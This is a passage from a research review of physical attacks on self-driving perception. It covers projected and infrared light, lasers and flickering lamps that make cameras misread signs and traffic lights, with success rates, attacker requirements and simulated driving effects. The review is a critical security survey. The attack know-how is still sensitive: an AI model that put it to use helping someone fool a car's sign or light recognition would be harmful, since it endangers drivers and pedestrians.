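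This reply doesn't address the detector that normally runs alongside the tracker. Muller and colleagues criticise an earlier attack because the detector could still find the object, and their own attack seems to have the same weakness. They also show a case in which lidar still registered the object in its true position after the attack had moved the tracker's box.

### Slowing the system with false objects

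Ma, Wang and colleagues used projected light to delay a driving system's output rather than make it incorrect. Their attack exploits the rule that a tracker keeps a track that no detection matches for R frames.

The projector repeats a series of patterns, each of which makes the detector report many small false objects. The false boxes differ in shape from one pattern to the next, so the tracker can't match them to existing tracks and creates new ones. Each pattern returns before its tracks expire, so the number of tracks keeps growing. If a frame contains K detections and the tracker holds M tracks, processing time grows as K·M² in the worst case. When Ma and colleagues added the patterns digitally to recorded driving video, the tracker held 104 times as many tracks as usual and took 374 times as long, which is slower growth than the worst case.

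Most of the false tracks never reach the planner, because the detector doesn't find the same object in enough consecutive frames to confirm it. If hundreds of false objects did reach it, the planner would probably stop the car. On one set of recordings, the system reported an average of 3.9 tracks under this attack, compared with 13.2 when the false objects appeared in the order used by an earlier attack.

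Ma and colleagues then projected the patterns in two parking areas, filmed them from the viewpoint of a turning car and ran the video through YOLOv5 and three trackers. The average delay was about 2.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel 35 metres. It ranged from 0.8–1.1 seconds with OC-SORT to 3.7–5.7 seconds with BoostTrack+. BoostTrack+ is the most accurate of the three, but it also compares the appearance of every box, which takes longer.

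Ma and colleagues tested the effect of the delay on two driving systems in simulators, without projecting any light. They inserted the delay they had measured for OC-SORT, the shortest of the three, and the simulated car hit a merging vehicle or ran a stop sign in 58 of 60 runs (97%). This shows that a delay of about a second is dangerous if it lasts, but a real car would have to stay within view of the projection long enough to build up the list of false tracks. The tests were also run at 25–35 mph, much faster than a car turning in a parking area.

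The delay might also be easier to prevent than a wrong detection. A limit on the total number of tracks would restrict M directly, but Ma and colleagues didn't test one. They varied several of the system's limits, including the maximum number of detections per frame, and the delay on recorded video never fell below 1.7 seconds.

### Light that changes with the view

An attacker could watch the car and keep adjusting the light to suit its current view, rather than use one pattern for the whole approach. *Embodied Laser Attack* (Sun, Huang and Wei, 2024) describes a system designed to do this with a single laser beam across a sign. A roadside camera observes the car, and a small network estimates from the car's position how the sign appears to the car's camera. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding choices that lead to errors), then selects the beam's angle, width and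 colour.

Sun and colleagues compared this system with one fixed beam optimised to work across many views. The test used video from the CARLA driving simulator, with four signs and three classifiers that neither method had used in its search. The fixed beam fooled the classifiers in 0% to 46% of frames, averaging 19%, while the adaptive beam fooled them in 16% to 73%, averaging 50%. However, the researchers gave the fixed-beam search only a tenth of the training data, so adaptation may not explain all of the difference.

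Adapting the light also helps more when the light is simple. A single beam has only three values to adjust, and no one combination works from every viewpoint. The *SLAP* patterns had hundreds of coloured squares, and at 120 lux a fixed pattern already fooled most of the models almost all the time, so adaptation could improve the results less.

The adaptive system also took 0.13 to 0.22 seconds to choose each beam, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 2 to 3 metres. *SLAP* found a further delay because the camera needed several frames to settle after the projected colour changed.

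In what Sun and colleagues call verification in the physical world, one person held a stop sign while another walked towards it with a camera. The researchers then added the laser beam to the video instead of firing a laser at the sign. The attack succeeded in 44% to 68% of frames, depending on the conditions. The test therefore included real camera movement and weather, but not how a laser reflects from a real sign or how visible it is in daylight.

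### Light that people cannot see

A bright pattern projected onto a stop sign is obvious to anyone nearby. People can't see a pattern in near-infrared light, but many camera sensors can detect it. A filter in front of the sensor would block this light, but Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* that many car cameras lack one because it adds cost and reduces visibility in poor light.

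An earlier attack from 2024, *Invisible Reflections* by Sato and colleagues, aimed infrared lasers at signs. A laser produces a large spot with few features to adjust. According to Zimmer and colleagues, this was enough to make a classifier misidentify a sign, but not to control which wrong answer it gave. They therefore projected a grid of lit and unlit squares, which offers many more combinations.

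Infrared light gives an attacker less control over colour than a visible projector does. Zimmer and colleagues model its effect on each colour channel c as

new value = old value + ρ_c × old red value

Here ρ_c is a measured factor, not the reflectance used above. It is largest for the red channel and shrinks as the ambient light increases. The attacker can choose which squares to light but can't set each square's colour separately.

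The tests used real signs under an average of about 1,000 lux, far brighter than in the *SLAP* drive. The infrared source was 2 metres from the sign. With a stationary camera outdoors, 80% to 100% of the patterns succeeded, depending on the attack's goal. The researchers then drove towards the signs from 30 metres away. The table shows the share of frames in which the attack achieved that goal.

| Goal | 10 km/h | 30 km/h |
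|---|---|---|
| Make a speed limit read as a lower one | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Make a speed limit read as a higher one | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Make a stop sign read as a speed limit | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Make a sign read as any other sign | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Hide a sign from a detector | 79.8% | 85.7% |

The untargeted attack succeeded less often than the targeted attacks, although it should be the easiest way to fool the classifier. Zimmer and colleagues attribute the fluctuations to small differences in the car's path and to changes over several hours of testing. Gaps of about ten points between the rows probably mean little.

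One of the videos gives unusually direct evidence of a stable error. The classifier gave the attacker's chosen answer in 162 of the 163 frames, so it must have done so in at least 81 consecutive frames, too many for a majority vote over recent frames to correct. But the classifier received images already cropped to the sign, so this result doesn't show whether a complete system would have located the sign in every frame.

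Bright ambient light also weakens infrared attacks. In the digital tests, attacks meant to make German speed-limit signs read as 20 km/h succeeded 92% of the time at a simulated 2,000 lux but only 41% at 4,000 lux. Both levels are well below full sunlight. Infrared's main advantage is that an attacker can make the light intense without passers-by noticing. Zimmer and colleagues used a camera without an infrared filter for most tests, and nine of ten patterns also worked on a second camera. They didn't test the recognition system of any production car.

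*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) describes a display for traffic signs that uses invisible infrared light. Its lights change so rapidly that they blend into an image, an effect called persistence of vision. An attacker could change the pattern and choose when to show it, whereas earlier infrared attacks, according to the paper, relied on static patterns or continuous light. In principle, the display could show one pattern to a distant car and another as the car came closer, so no single pattern would have to work for the whole approach. But someone would first have to install the display on the sign, which isn't necessary with a projector.

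## Flickering light and cameras that read an image line by line

People can't see a pattern projected onto a road sign in infrared light, or in visible light that flickers too fast for them to notice. A lamp that flickers this fast seems to shine steadily, but a camera with a rolling shutter, which reads an image line by line, records the flicker as coloured stripes that can make a classifier misread the sign. It is much harder to make the classifier keep misreading the sign as a car approaches, because the position of the stripes depends on the timing of both the lamp and the camera.

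### How flicker becomes stripes

If a lamp flashes red and then blue while a rolling shutter scans down the image line by line, the lines exposed during the red flash turn reddish and the later ones turn bluish. A global shutter exposes all the lines at once, so the same two flashes would tint the whole picture evenly.

In 2021, Sayles, Hooda and colleagues, in *Invisible Perturbations*, described the effect with an exposure equation. In the symbols used earlier for projected light, the brightness of a pixel in line v is

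I = eρ(a + p·g(v)), with g(v) = (1/T) ∫ f(t) dt

The integral runs over the exposure of line v, which starts at a slightly different moment for each line and lasts a time T. The lamp's light at full power is p, and f(t) is the share of full power it emits at time t. So g(v) is the lamp's average output while the camera exposes line v. If the lamp is steady, g is the same for every line and the equation reduces to the one for a projector.

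A long exposure blurs the stripes because each line averages the lamp's output over a longer time. Suppose a camera takes 3 milliseconds to read a distant sign from top to bottom. With a 1-millisecond exposure, the top and bottom lines record different moments and can have entirely different colours. With a 4-millisecond exposure, those two lines share a quarter of their exposure time, and lines closer together share much more, so the colours blend.

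Like a projector, the flickering lamp has to be bright enough to show up against ambient light. It gives an attacker less control over the pattern because it can only change the colour and brightness of whole lines of the image, while a projector can light each part of a sign differently.

### From a coffee mug to traffic lights

Sayles and colleagues used their equation to search for flicker patterns that would make a classifier misidentify everyday objects. They could not synchronise the lamp with the camera, so they looked for patterns that would work wherever the stripes landed. At an exposure of 1/2000 of a second, the classifier labelled a coffee mug "perfume" in 84% of 167 photographs taken from various positions. At 1/750 of a second, another pattern did the same in 72% of 194 photographs. The attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 of a second.

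Stripes produced some wrong answers more reliably than others. In simulation, the mug was classified as perfume 99% of the time, but a rifle was classified as binoculars only 35% of the time. Sayles and colleagues scored each photograph separately. They expected the attack to be used indoors, for example through a hacked light bulb in view of a home security camera.

In *They See Me Rollin'*, Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021) pointed a flickering laser straight at the camera. The resulting stripes could hide up to 75% of the objects that a detector would otherwise have found. The researchers assumed the attacker couldn't see the camera's output, so the stripes fell at random heights and couldn't be aimed at a particular object.

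Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rolling Colors*, needed more precision because they wanted to change the apparent colour of a traffic light. They used a laser to put a single red or green stripe across the light. The stripe had to cover the whole light, because a narrower one broke up the light's outline and often caused the detector to miss the light. They tested two open-source recognition systems, including Apollo's, and five cameras, one of which had a sensor they believed Tesla used.

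| Test | Red light read as green | Green light read as red |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated stripes on road photographs | 18.2% | 34.4% |
| Real laser, stationary camera, average of all cameras and systems | 20.5% | 45.0% |
| Same test, most vulnerable camera | 30% | 86.25% |
| Laser aimed from the roadside at a moving car | 42.1% (16 of 38 drives) | 18% (9 of 50 drives) |

The widely quoted 86.25% is therefore the result for one camera and for making a green light look red. This is the less dangerous of the two errors, because the car may stop and block traffic rather than drive into it. In the stationary tests, the systems also failed to find the light in 35% of the attempts to turn red into green and 27% of the attempts to turn green into red.

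To see whether the error would last, Yan and colleagues first put the laser inside the car so that aiming wasn't a problem. They drove at 5–20 km/h towards a light 30 metres away, and Apollo's system misread it over consecutive frames in 23 of 27 drives. The longest error in each direction lasted more than a second, or over 30 frames at 30 frames per second. That is long enough to delete a track if R is 5, but not if R is 60.

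The researchers then aimed the laser by hand from the roadside, 40–80 metres from the car. They kept it on the camera in nearly nine drives out of ten, but the system misread the light in only 25 of 88. They blame unsteady aim for the lower rate. That doesn't explain why turning red into green, which was harder in the stationary tests, became easier in the drives. *Fool the Stoplight*, a study of printed patches placed near traffic lights, still describes green-to-red as the stronger attack, which fits only the stationary results.

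Timing was the other obstacle, because an attacker without feedback from the camera can't tell where in the picture the stripe will fall. Yan and colleagues suggest letting the stripe drift slowly down the image so that it covers the light for a few seconds. This could produce a fairly long error, but the attacker would not control when it began.

### Why the stripes move

In *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) mainly aimed to cause stable errors. Their system, GhostStripe, lights a traffic sign with a flickering lamp placed close to it, so an attacker doesn't have to aim a light at the car's camera. Their journal version, *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign* (2025), adds more tests and a defence.

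One cause of unstable answers is a mismatch in timing between the lamp and the camera. If the lamp's pattern repeats slightly faster or slower than the camera takes frames, each frame captures the pattern at a different point, and the stripes roll up or down the picture. With a mismatch of 1%, they move by about 1% of the picture's height per frame. A sign that takes up a tenth of the height would then have completely different stripes after ten frames, or a third of a second. If the timing matches exactly, the stripes stay still.

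Keeping the stripes still in the image isn't enough, though, because the sign moves. As the car drives from 32 metres away to 10, the sign becomes 3.2 times as tall in the image and moves towards the edge. A shadow or projected pattern on the sign would move with it, but the stripes stay in place, like a raindrop on the windscreen. GhostStripe therefore tracks the car, calculates where the sign should appear in its camera's image, and stretches and shifts the pattern to match.

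An untargeted attack can tolerate more uncertainty than a targeted one. Even when the lamp keeps pace with the camera, the attacker doesn't know at what height the stripes will settle. This may not matter for an untargeted attack, as long as the pattern causes some mistake at most heights. The sign might be misread as "yield" with the stripes at one height and as "speed limit 30" at another, but the misreading should stay roughly the same throughout the approach because the height does. To cause a chosen misreading, the attacker also has to know when each frame begins, so that the stripes land in the right place.

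The untargeted version requires a harder search because a single pattern has to work at every height. In tests before the road trials, it succeeded at 87.2% of heights when the researchers had access to the classifier's internals and 81.1% when they had only its outputs. The targeted version, which has to work only within a narrow range of heights, succeeded every time.

### A stop sign on a real road

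The main test used a real car, a stop sign and the main camera model in Apollo's reference design, mounted behind the windscreen. The car drove at about 10 km/h in partly cloudy daylight, and the camera could see the whole sign from 32 metres away down to 10 metres. The classifier had read every sign correctly in test footage without the attack. The researchers planned the attack for an exposure of 1/1000 of a second.

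The table gives averages over many drives. The third column shows the share of all frames that received the most common wrong answer or, in the targeted versions, the attacker's chosen answer, "priority road".

| Method | Frames with any wrong answer | Frames with the main or chosen wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random stripes | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Earlier method, based on Sayles and colleagues | 54.5% | 22.4% |
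| Untargeted GhostStripe, classifier's internals known | 81.5% | about 50% |
| Untargeted GhostStripe, only outputs known | 73.4% | about 50% |
| Targeted GhostStripe, internals known | at least 89.5% in every drive | 83.2% |
| Targeted GhostStripe, only outputs known | at least 89.5% in every drive | 82.4% |
| Targeted GhostStripe without following the car | 48.2% | 35.3% |

The earlier method made the classifier wrong in more than half the frames, but the answers kept changing. Their average entropy over 1.5 seconds was 2.55 bits, about as mixed as an even split between six answers. A car that takes a majority vote over recent frames would rarely settle on one wrong sign. The last row of the table shows that when the targeted attack did not follow the car, it worked only while the sign happened to pass through the right part of the picture.

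Guo and colleagues also report that, in the best drives, the classifier gave the same wrong answer in over 94% of frames for the untargeted version and over 97% for the targeted one. The averages on this measure were about 50% and 83%. The 81.5% average for the untargeted version includes wrong answers of any kind, so it isn't comparable with the 94%.

The attack's success varied widely between drives. When the attacker knew the classifier's internals, the untargeted version caused errors in an average of 81.5% of frames, but the median was 96.8%. In half the drives, therefore, the classifier was wrong in almost every frame, while a minority of drives where the attack worked poorly pulled the average down. This is what one would expect if the height of the stripes is set by chance at the start of a drive and then stays the same, helping or hindering the attack throughout. The errors are strongly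 correlated within a drive, which is the pattern that trackers and voting schemes handle worst.

The researchers plot the answers from selected drives but don't tabulate the longest run of wrong frames. The speed and distance give a rough minimum for that run. Covering 22 metres at 10 km/h takes about 8 seconds, or 238 frames at 30 frames per second. If 97% of those frames had the chosen answer, the longest run must have been at least 29 frames, however the other 7 were spread. At 94% the minimum is 15 frames, and at the targeted average of 83% it is 5. The real runs were probably much longer, because many of the other answers came early in the approach, when the sign was small.

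### Distance, speed and exposure

When the sign first came fully into view, the targeted attack made the classifier wrong in 77.6% of frames but produced the attacker's chosen answer in only 46.7%. Within 25 metres, these figures rose above 97% and 80%. The attack is weaker from far away because less of the lamp's light reaches the camera. A distant sign also covers fewer lines of the image, so the camera scans it in less time and the stripes blur together. The same happens with wider-view cameras because signs look smaller in their images. Telephoto cameras, which can read signs from furthest away, are the easiest to mislead.

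The car's speed made no noticeable difference at 10, 20 or 30 km/h, which suggests the system could follow the car well enough at those speeds. A faster car would spend less time in range. At 50 km/h, it would cover the same 22 metres in 1.6 seconds, or about 48 frames. Guo and colleagues expect that very high speeds would also require a quicker system.

Exposure time has a more serious effect. In a one-tenth-scale indoor test, the targeted attack worked at every distance tested with exposures of 1/750 of a second or shorter. At 1/500 of a second it worked only at distances equivalent to less than 17.5 metres. At 1/250 it never produced the chosen answer, and the untargeted attack caused errors only close to the sign. Guo and colleagues argue that this is only a minor obstacle because cameras on moving cars usually need exposures under 1/500 of a second to avoid motion blur, a claim for which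 they cite a general photography guide.

Dusk is the best time for a projector, but it could be too dark for a rolling-shutter attack unless the camera's software keeps exposures short. GhostStripe's targeted version failed at an exposure of 4 milliseconds, and the camera in the *SLAP* projector tests used more than twice that even at 600 lux. If its exposure kept shortening in proportion to the light, that camera would need about 2,700 lux to reach 1/500 of a second (2 milliseconds).

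In bright light, by contrast, the exposure is short but the lamp is too weak. The attack succeeded less often as the researchers turned up the studio lights in the indoor test, and they advise an attacker to avoid signs in direct sunlight. The attack seems to work best in moderate daylight, such as under cloud or in shade, which still covers many hours of driving.

In brighter conditions, a stop sign with reflective sheeting was harder to attack at long range than a matte one, possibly because it reflected less of the lamp's light and more of the ambient light towards the camera. Road signs are usually reflective, but the main drives appear to have used the matte sign, so their results may somewhat overstate how well the attack works on real roads in bright weather.

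### Signs and classifiers that were harder to fool

The researchers also tested other signs with a stationary camera 16 metres away. The figures below are for the untargeted version.

| Sign | Wrong frames, internals known | Wrong frames, only outputs known |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 89.8% | 81.9% |
| Speed limit 30 km/h | 92.3% | 73.3% |
| Speed limit 80 km/h | 75.0% | 70.8% |
| Yield | 54.8% | 0% |

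The yield sign was the hardest to attack, probably because no other common sign is an upside-down triangle, and stripes can't hide a shape. The success of targeted attacks depended heavily on which wrong answer was chosen. With access only to the classifier's outputs, the attack made an 80 km/h sign read as 30 km/h in every frame but as a stop sign in only 10.9%. With access to the internals, it made the sign read as a stop sign in 99.6% of frames.

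On the yield sign, the untargeted attack fooled a second classifier with a different design in only 27.3% of frames, but a targeted attack made it read the sign as a 30 km/h limit in 97.8%. Untargeted attacks are normally easier, but here the untargeted pattern had to work wherever the stripes landed, while the targeted one could rely on their position. An untargeted rolling-shutter attack does, however, need less knowledge of the camera's timing.

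Guo and colleagues also ran the striped sign images from the road test through this second classifier, which the attack was not designed for. Both versions of the attack were less effective. The targeted version weakened much more, because stripes that make one network classify a sign as "priority road" won't necessarily have the same effect on another.

All of these results concern the classifier, which reads the sign after a detector finds it. GhostStripe is much better at changing what a sign appears to mean than at hiding it. The detector was almost unaffected in the road test. In a separate simulation, the researchers had less success when they tried to hide the sign from a detector, and they needed a shorter exposure and a shorter distance.

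### What an attacker would need

Before the car arrives, the attacker has to know its camera's focal length, sensor size, resolution and frame rate. They also need to estimate its exposure, and either know the internals of the sign classifier or have a working copy to test patterns on. Data sheets may supply the camera's details. A carmaker's classifier would be harder to obtain, but the researchers suggest an attacker could get it through open code, reverse engineering or persuading an employee.

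During the attack, someone has to measure the car's position continuously, and the light can be tuned to only one vehicle at a time. If a second car of the same model approaches in another lane, the sign will appear at a different height and size in its camera image. GhostStripe is therefore poorly suited to disrupting traffic in general, and more plausible as a way to target one particular car.

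For the targeted version, the attacker also needs physical access to the car beforehand, to attach a device that reveals when each frame begins. The researchers suggest that a dishonest garage could do this. But someone who can tamper with a car's camera in a garage has simpler ways to cause a crash, so the 83% average and the 97% from the best drive are weak evidence about the risk from a stranger at the roadside.

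The untargeted version is the more realistic threat, and it may be enough for a stop sign, because a car that reads the sign as anything else might not stop. With a speed limit sign, an uncontrolled error could slow the car down as easily as speed it up. Nobody has shown GhostStripe making a car miss a stop or change speed. Guo and colleagues could find no publicly available driving system that acts on the signs it reads as it drives, so they tested only the classifier's output.

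### Cameras that merge several exposures

Many cameras merge a short and a long exposure of the same scene to preserve detail in both bright and dark areas. This technique, called temporal high dynamic range (HDR), relies on the light staying the same between exposures. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) disrupted it by shining a pulsed light at the camera. The pulses add more light to some exposures than to others, which can cause the merging software to darken or brighten the whole picture.

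This attack doesn't require exact synchronisation or knowledge of the network that will read the image. It is also cruder, because it spoils the image instead of making the network give an answer the attacker chose. Compared with a steady light of the same brightness, the pulses made half the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro at least 80% darker. Frames from other cameras mostly became brighter. One camera that doesn't merge exposures also produced severely darkened images in 27% of frames, so merging can't be the only cause.

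Domeke and colleagues then tested a device running openpilot in a parked car, with the light 3 metres away. The area around a traffic cone darkened severely in 23.0% of frames, and openpilot's display stopped showing a planned path. In a ten-second clip at 30 frames per second, that could be one run of about 70 darkened frames or many short runs that a tracker would bridge. In simulation, the effect weakened sharply beyond about 10 metres, and in daytime it changed image brightness by less than about 8% even at the closest range.

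Ordinary lamps can cause similar faults without an attacker. Köhler and colleagues note that dimmed LEDs often leave bright bands in indoor video. An LED that flickers during an HDR capture may be lit in one exposure and dark in the next. There is little evidence on road signs, but Guo and colleagues surveyed urban sites for stripes caused by flickering street lamps and found none on any traffic sign.

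## What lasting perception errors do to driving in simulation

A car that misses a stop sign for three seconds may still stop in time if it detects the sign while there is room to brake. The effect of an error therefore depends on when it happens as well as how long it lasts. Most experiments with light and weather measure only the output of a detector or classifier. To study how errors affect driving, researchers usually use simulators, which connect that output to tracking, planning and control.

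### Errors that a car can correct

In an open-loop test, researchers run a model on recorded video, which stays the same whatever the model does. In a closed-loop test, the model's decisions move the car, which changes what its camera sees next. A small steering error can then fade as the car steers back, or grow as the car drifts towards the kerb.

Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020), in *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving*, argued that a car whose steering changes what its camera sees next is harder to fool than open-loop tests suggest. If a pattern on the road makes the car swerve towards the opposite lane, the next frames show it heading the wrong way, and the controller steers it back. The pattern may also stop working because the car now sees it from a new position.

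They tested this with rectangles painted on the road in the CARLA simulator. The driver was a neural network that steered from camera images alone. They recorded each drive three times, once normally, once with random nudges to the left and once with nudges to the right. A gradient-based search then looked for rectangles that turned the steering in one direction, both from the normal path and from a path already displaced that way.

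With five rectangles, a search that used only the normal path produced an average penalty of 4.17 points in traffic, where a lane violation adds 2 points and hitting a pedestrian adds 9. Adding the two recordings of nudged drives to the search raised the average penalty to 6.65, although the car's average deviation from its path, measured on empty roads, rose only from 1.23 to 1.33. The car's self-correction had therefore prevented many infractions in the first search, and the added recordings overcame much of it.

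Self-correction should help less against fog or a drop on the windscreen than against a shadow on the road. A shadow, like paint on the road, looks different once the car has moved. Fog surrounds the car wherever it goes, and the drop travels with it, so steering back doesn't restore a clear view.

### Stop signs and braking distance

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether attacks that hide a stop sign from a detector make a car run the sign. They chose the most effective published attack on each of four detectors, printed the altered signs at full size and filmed them beside a real road at distances from 45 metres down to 4. The footage gave them a detection rate for each stretch of about 5 metres. In a simulator, they then randomly deleted the car's stop-sign detections to match those rates. The simulated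 car used a Kalman-filter tracker, a planner from Apollo and speed control from openpilot.

None of the attacks caused a violation at 25, 30 or 35 mph, although the strongest had an average success rate of 71.2%. In every run, the tracker had registered the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance, which is about 15 metres at 30 mph.

The 71.2% also overstates the attack's effect. It is an average over nine distance ranges, and the detector, YOLOv2, never found even the unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. Its average miss rate for the unaltered sign over the same ranges was 66.4%. The attack made a real difference only within 10 metres, about the distance a car needs to stop from 25 mph.

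Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the movement of the car. A sign of width L at distance D appears in the image with width s = fL/D, where f is the camera's focal length. For a car at constant speed v with a frame rate η, the number of frames recorded per unit of image width is

dF/ds = ηLf / (v·s²)

The camera therefore records four times as many frames per pixel of width when the sign is 50 pixels wide as when it is 100. Earlier attacks weighted all sign sizes equally in their searches. The redesigned search weighted sizes by this formula and covered only the distances between the first possible detection and the minimum braking distance. The table shows how often the car ran the sign in ten runs at each speed.

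| Detector | Speed | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

Higher speeds made the attack easier because a faster car has to start braking further away, where the sign is small and easier to hide. Gentle braking has the same effect. At 35 mph, a car needs about 20 metres to stop if it brakes at 6.0 m/s², but 36 metres at 3.4 m/s². With the gentler braking, even the original attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source driving system. Earlier attacks were therefore found to have no effect on driving partly because the car braked as hard as it could. The finding also didn't hold for pedestrians, since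 an existing attack printed on a T-shirt led to collisions in about 47% of runs. The redesigned version raised this to 82%.

Deleting detections at random also made the test easier for the car, because independent errors rarely persist over many consecutive frames. The original attack on YOLOv3 hid the sign in 12.7% of frames at 15–20 metres. If all those frames had come from approaches where the detector missed the sign for that whole stretch, up to one car in eight could have run the sign at 30 mph.

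Braking distance also limits what the road tests with light can show. At 50 km/h, a car needs about 16 metres to stop with hard braking and 28 metres with gentle braking. The *SLAP* projector test on the road measured errors only from 18 metres down to 7, mostly too close for a car at that speed to stop in time anyway. The GhostStripe test with a flickering lamp started at 32 metres, but the attack was weakest at the far end of its range.

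### Driving agents in simulated weather

Studies in CARLA usually vary the weather with fixed presets, such as "HardRainNoon" and "ClearSunset", according to *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025). Researchers often train an agent in mild conditions and test it in harder ones. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did this with four agents that learned by trial and error to drive along a motorway at clear noon. The table gives the average distance they drove without a collision, within a limit of 1,000 time steps.

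| Agent | Clear noon | Wet noon | Hard rain at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 472 | 468 | 306 |
| SVEA | 297 | 353 | 268 |
| SGQN | 614 | 473 | 406 |
| SCPL | 643 | 564 | 442 |

Hard rain shortened the drives by 10% to 35%. Sunset was also difficult for every agent except SCPL, the paper's own method, so a change of light alone can make driving harder. The rain results are harder to attribute to the camera because the test conditions included slippery surfaces. They also varied a lot between runs. In hard rain, SCPL averaged 442 with a spread of 199.

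Other closed-loop results combine weather with many other difficulties. Bench2Drive, a benchmark described in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025), has 220 scenarios that mix heavy rain, dense fog and darkness with merging, overtaking and junctions, so an overall score can't show how much harm the weather did. *Adding Thermal Awareness to Visual Systems in Real-Time via Distilled Diffusion Models* (2026) isolates visibility better by testing one driving agent in heavy fog and night-time glare, in a familiar town and an unfamiliar one. Adding thermal information to the camera images made the driving safer in all four combinations, so poor visibility probably caused some of the original failures.

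The usual score also doesn't show how a car failed or how long the perception error lasted. *AD²* (2026), which tests attacks on two end-to-end models, explains that CARLA's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction. A car that stops safely in fog after 49% of its route therefore gets the same score as one that finishes but commits two infractions with a factor of 0.7 each.

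A change in weather or light can also weaken an attack. Yang and colleagues optimised their painted rectangles for clear noon, then tested them in other conditions. The average penalty with five rectangles fell from 6.65 points at clear noon to 5.87 under cloud, 5.26 in rain and 4.37 at sunset. The change in light probably made the rectangles look different from the ones the search had chosen.

### A real car with artificial weather

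The most direct comparison of open-loop and closed-loop results comes from tests on a real car, a Volkswagen Passat. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) added artificial weather, blur and other effects to the car's live camera images. A fairly small neural network chose the steering angle from each image. The car drove at 20 km/h on a street with curves and parked vehicles but no lane markings.

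The researchers first applied the same effects to a recorded drive and measured the average squared change in steering. On the road, they started with the strongest of five severity levels and lowered the severity after each failure. The table shows the results for light and weather.

| Artificial effect | Average steering error in recorded video | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | Steering too erratic to start at levels 2–5 |
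| Sun glare | 1.27 | Turned too little in a curve at levels 3–5 |
| Frost | 1.11 | Steered too sharply at level 2, collided at levels 3–5 |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | Completed the route at level 5 |
| Darkness | 0.56 | Turned too little in a curve at level 5 |
| Smoke | 0.40 | Steering too erratic to start at level 5 |
| Snow | 0.21 | Completed the route at level 5 |

The errors measured on the recording partly predicted the worst effects but ranked the others poorly. Raindrops changed the steering on the recording more than darkness did, yet in simulation the car completed its route with raindrops and failed in the dark. Pixelation had an average error of only 0.10, but at the highest level of pixelation the car steered too sharply and failed after 72% of the route.

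One likely reason is that squared error ignores direction. Steering errors that alternate between left and right largely cancel out, while a small error that stays in one direction accumulates. A car pointing 3 degrees off course for two seconds drifts about 0.6 metres at 20 km/h and 1.5 metres at 50 km/h. Among completed drives, the steering jumped most from frame to frame under one colour adjustment, but the car still finished the route at the highest level of that adjustment. Lambertenghi and colleagues also point out the opposite pattern, in which the car steers smoothly along a biased path.

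The test shows that artificial glare and darkness can send a real car off course, but it covered only one street and one simple network, and the researchers appear to have driven only once at each severity level. They also had to leave out fog and falling rain because their software drew these too slowly for live driving. Fog took 288 milliseconds per frame, while the camera delivered a new image every 33 milliseconds.

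### Searching for the worst conditions

Few published studies search for the light or weather that does most harm in closed-loop driving. Judging by the methods in the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), searches for dangerous situations mostly change the behaviour of other vehicles. Work on light and weather tends to test perception but not driving. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) mapped how sensitive the detector YOLOv8 was to combinations of fog density and sun height in CARLA. *ALLUDE* (2026), a test bench for attacks on detectors, offers clear skies at noon, dusk and night, and three strengths each of rain and fog. Its camera moves along set paths, so a missed object doesn't change what the camera records next. The spotlight search described earlier used closed-loop trials,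 but on robots performing tasks, not on cars.

Computing time doesn't seem to explain the gap. Yang and colleagues compared their method with an older one that ran 1,000 simulated drives for every painted pattern, which took 7 to 25 hours. Testing every combination of ten sun heights, ten fog densities and five strengths of rain would take only 500 drives per route. Recording the longest run of missed frames on each drive would show whether the car failed because of a lasting error.

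A search like this needs some measure of how likely the weather is, or it will select only the most extreme conditions, such as the thickest fog at midnight. The survey describes a suitable method called adaptive stress testing, which looks for disturbances that cause a failure but are still probable under a model of normal conditions. Applied to weather, it could look for the most ordinary drizzle or low sun that makes a car leave its lane.

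### Lasting errors from other kinds of attack

Studies of vehicle paint, printed patches and pixel noise offer some evidence about what lasting errors do, though none of them tested light or weather. Ju and colleagues followed an error from detection to braking. Their pattern, painted on another vehicle, shifted that vehicle's detected position by an average of 0.12, 0.29 and 0.52 metres over three consecutive frames. The tracker and predictor treated this as the start of a turn into the car's path, and the vehicle's predicted path was wrong by about 3 metres on average. The planner then braked hard in 55% of scenes with one set of tracking, prediction and planning software, and in 62% with another.

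The steadiness of the drift mattered more than its final size. In a separate comparison, Ju and colleagues removed the part of the search that rewarded even steps from frame to frame. The final shift fell by a quarter, from 0.68 to 0.51 metres, but hard braking fell more sharply, from 57.5% to 26.7% of scenes with the first set of software and from 65.0% to 41.7% with the second.

The headline success rate of 87.5% is weaker evidence because it comes from only eight scenes with vans, and the pattern was fitted and tested on the same scenes. The whole study also used recorded video, so it shows that the planner commanded hard braking but not how long the car would have kept braking once the view changed.

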